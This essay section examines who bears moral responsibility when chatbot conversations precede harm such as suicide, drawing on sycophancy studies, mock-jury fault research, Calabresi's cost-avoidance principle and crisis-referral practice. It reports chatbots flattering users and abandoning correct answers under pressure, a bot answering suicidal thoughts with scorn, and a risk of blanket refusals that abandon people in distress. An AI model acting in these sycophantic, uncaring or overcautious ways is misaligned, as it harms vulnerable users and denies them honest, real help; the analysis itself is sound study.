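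### Can sycophancy be the user's doing?

A developer could argue that a sycophantic chatbot only gives people what they want. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes the chatbot as a mirror of its user. Some ChatGPT users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) hold users responsible for sycophancy, and some think everyone's taste for validation has shaped the model. Others blame training methods or a business decision to keep people engaged.

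The argument confuses the person in crisis with the raters who preferred agreeable replies and the millions who clicked a thumbs-up button, who are mostly different people. A user can bring out sycophancy by asking for sympathy or objecting to advice, but the model already had the tendency to give way. The developer, not users as a group, decides how much user approval counts in training, and it may have reasons to count it heavily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people trusted sycophantic models more, and argues that developers have little incentive to curb a trait that drives engagement.

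Newer evidence further weakens the link with users' wishes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published their methods. It tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and protected users' self-image. Between pretraining and preference training, the models were trained to imitate large sets of example answers. After that stage, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

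Yang and colleagues infer that developers' choices of training material may matter more than people's preferences. But they note that other companies' chatbots, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of the example answers. People's taste for agreement may therefore have entered indirectly. The preferred replies in the training data also scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones in all three model families. And OpenAI suspected that a signal based on users' ratings contributed to the sycophancy of the update it withdrew in April 2025, which involved a much larger model.

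On either explanation, the developer chose the material or the weight it gave to approval. Someone who knows that a chatbot gives way to flattery or complaint can still deliberately use its sycophancy to circumvent safeguards, but a lonely person who says that a helpline feels cold is not doing this.

### Do adults own their choices?

The best argument for holding users responsible is that doing so respects them. Adults make dangerous decisions all the time, and treating them as unable to answer for what they type would be condescending and could justify a good deal of surveillance. A participant in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) gave the everyday version of this argument: "You can always just walk away." In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), six participants held the user responsible in a scenario about excessive flattery, and one said the user "just blindly trust[s]" the chatbot.

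Walking away from a chatbot is harder for someone who thinks it is the only one who understands them than for someone who can see that arguing with it is pointless. Expecting users to walk away also assumes that they can recognise flattery, which they often can't. Accepting the terms of use doesn't settle who is responsible either. Lange argues that a developer's duties grow with the reliance it has encouraged, whatever the user agreed to at the start. Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* felt that companies used disclaimers to deflect blame.

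The argument does refute the idea that a developer must answer for everything an adult does after a conversation. When an adult who is thinking clearly hides his purpose and gets around a reasonable safeguard, he makes a choice that the developer can't see or easily prevent.

Crisis and youth both weaken a person's control over such choices, but neither removes it. Saltz and Leibowicz observe that suicidal risk can rise and fall within one conversation, and the capacity to choose may rise and fall with it. A user might be fully responsible for a lie he tells at noon and much less so for one he tells at midnight. A developer can't measure this, but it can act on what a user has disclosed and assume that some users who disclose nothing are in crisis too. It shouldn't treat everyone who mentions suicide as incapable of making decisions, which would be insulting and would teach people to keep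 quiet.

### Why blame need not add up to 100%

People often reason as if each harm carried a fixed amount of blame, so that blaming the developer more must mean blaming the user less. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. Participants rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, with no instruction to make the scores add up to a fixed total. When the user had given only a harmless instruction to make money, adding a careless developer to the story lowered the user's ratings, even though the user had now also left the system unsupervised. Describing the AI as two components instead of one cut the user's average blame from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user's instruction was just as harmless.

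Each party's responsibility depends on what it did and knew, whether or not somebody else was also at fault. Suppose two factories each dump enough waste into a lake to kill all the fish. Neither is less responsible because the other did it too. If it took the waste from both to kill the fish, each factory contributed only part of the cause, but that would be equally true if the rest of the poison had come from a natural spring.

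Neither a user's lie nor a developer's weak safeguard excuses the other, but the two can be connected. If months of flattering replies have worn down a user's judgment, he is less responsible because he chose less freely. The developer is responsible for having helped to wear down his judgment, not for blame transferred from the user.

Compensation is different, because the payments have to add up to the loss. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide a fixed total of fault in invented cases involving AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of business data. About 36% put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked everyone to divide the total again.

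In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company that had deployed it. Part of this is arithmetic, since removing one party increases everyone else's share. But in 27% of the verdicts, the victim or the user gained more than a proportional increase would explain. None of the cases involved suicide, but the result is a reason to be careful with the phrase "the chatbot did it", because blame that people place on a machine may later shift to the person it harmed.

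### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This gives that party a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm. He and Jon Hirschoff later asked which party was in the best position to compare the cost of precautions with the cost of accidents and act on the result.

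The measure with the lowest total cost may not be the cheapest way to prevent harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that harmful answers about suicide do $50 million of damage a year. A filter that blocks usable details costs the developer and its honest users $5 million and prevents $30 million of the damage, or about 17 cents per dollar of damage prevented. A warning that tells users not to seek such answers costs only $500,000, but it prevents just $1 million of damage because people in crisis ignore it, which works out to 50 cents per dollar.

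The developer will usually be better placed to prevent harm than a user in crisis, who may be unable to weigh risks at all. It can also fix a weakness for every user at once. Nguyen and colleagues quote a related argument from Justice Traynor, who wrote in a 1944 California case that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public.

But the argument doesn't always make the developer responsible. The security tester can easily prevent harm from her attack by keeping it private, while a developer might spend heavily and still miss it. For a child, a parent may be able to prevent harm more easily than either the child or the developer, if the parent knows there is a problem. The five questions help here too, because a disclosure and a known remedy both make prevention easier for the developer.

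Calabresi's principle is about who should bear costs, and it could require a company to pay even if it had done nothing wrong. It supports moral blame only with a further premise, that someone who can easily prevent a death ought to do so. Most people accept some version of that premise. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the parties in each case by whether participants thought each party had an obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% expected if shares had been assigned at random.

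### Would blame make chatbots too cautious?

If a developer must answer for every death that follows a conversation but gets no credit for the crises its chatbot eases, it has a reason to make the chatbot refuse too much. Child-safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) warned that a refusal could leave a young person in danger with no response. They also criticised chatbots for missing clues in the context and supplying potentially dangerous information. One expert found it hard to judge an answer because young people "can easily just Google" the subject. However, a chatbot may still make such information easier to get.

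The danger of overcaution is a reason to be precise about what deserves blame. Criticising a developer because its chatbot discussed suicide encourages it to end those discussions, whereas criticism for giving usable details to someone who has just disclosed a plan encourages it only to withhold such details in that situation. If people also hold the developer responsible when its chatbot abandons someone in distress, refusing everything is no longer the safe choice.

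### What do repeated referrals show?

OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals in *Raine* can support either side. The referrals are some evidence that the company tried to protect the user, but they also mean that something in the system had treated his messages as a sign of possible danger, which makes any later harmful answer harder to excuse.

Crisis workers' training suggests that a referral is only part of helping someone at risk. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a common method called QPR, for "question, persuade, refer", in which a volunteer asks directly whether the person is thinking of suicide, persuades them to accept help, and then refers them to it. A chatbot that displays a phone number has taken only the last of these steps. If it then answers a dangerous question, it undoes much of the good the number might have done.

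Recognising danger doesn't guarantee a caring reply. In one conversation that Liao and colleagues simulated, Character.AI's "Therapist" recognised a middle-aged man's suicidal thoughts but responded with scorn. In the real chat histories that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots acknowledged the pain of suicidal users 66.2% of the time, more often than they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help.

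A referral to a helpline does not prove that any employee knew about the user's message, because a single word may have prompted the model to add the number. But OpenAI chose to train its models to make referrals, so it had already decided that certain messages called for special care. It was responsible for deciding what else should happen after such a message, including whether the model could still answer a practical question.

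Helpline referrals also affect the judgment of the user's responsibility, because responsibility requires knowledge, and someone who has seen the number many times has at least been told of an alternative. How much this counts depends on whether he could still believe that calling would help and whether the chatbot's other replies had encouraged him to think that nobody else would understand.
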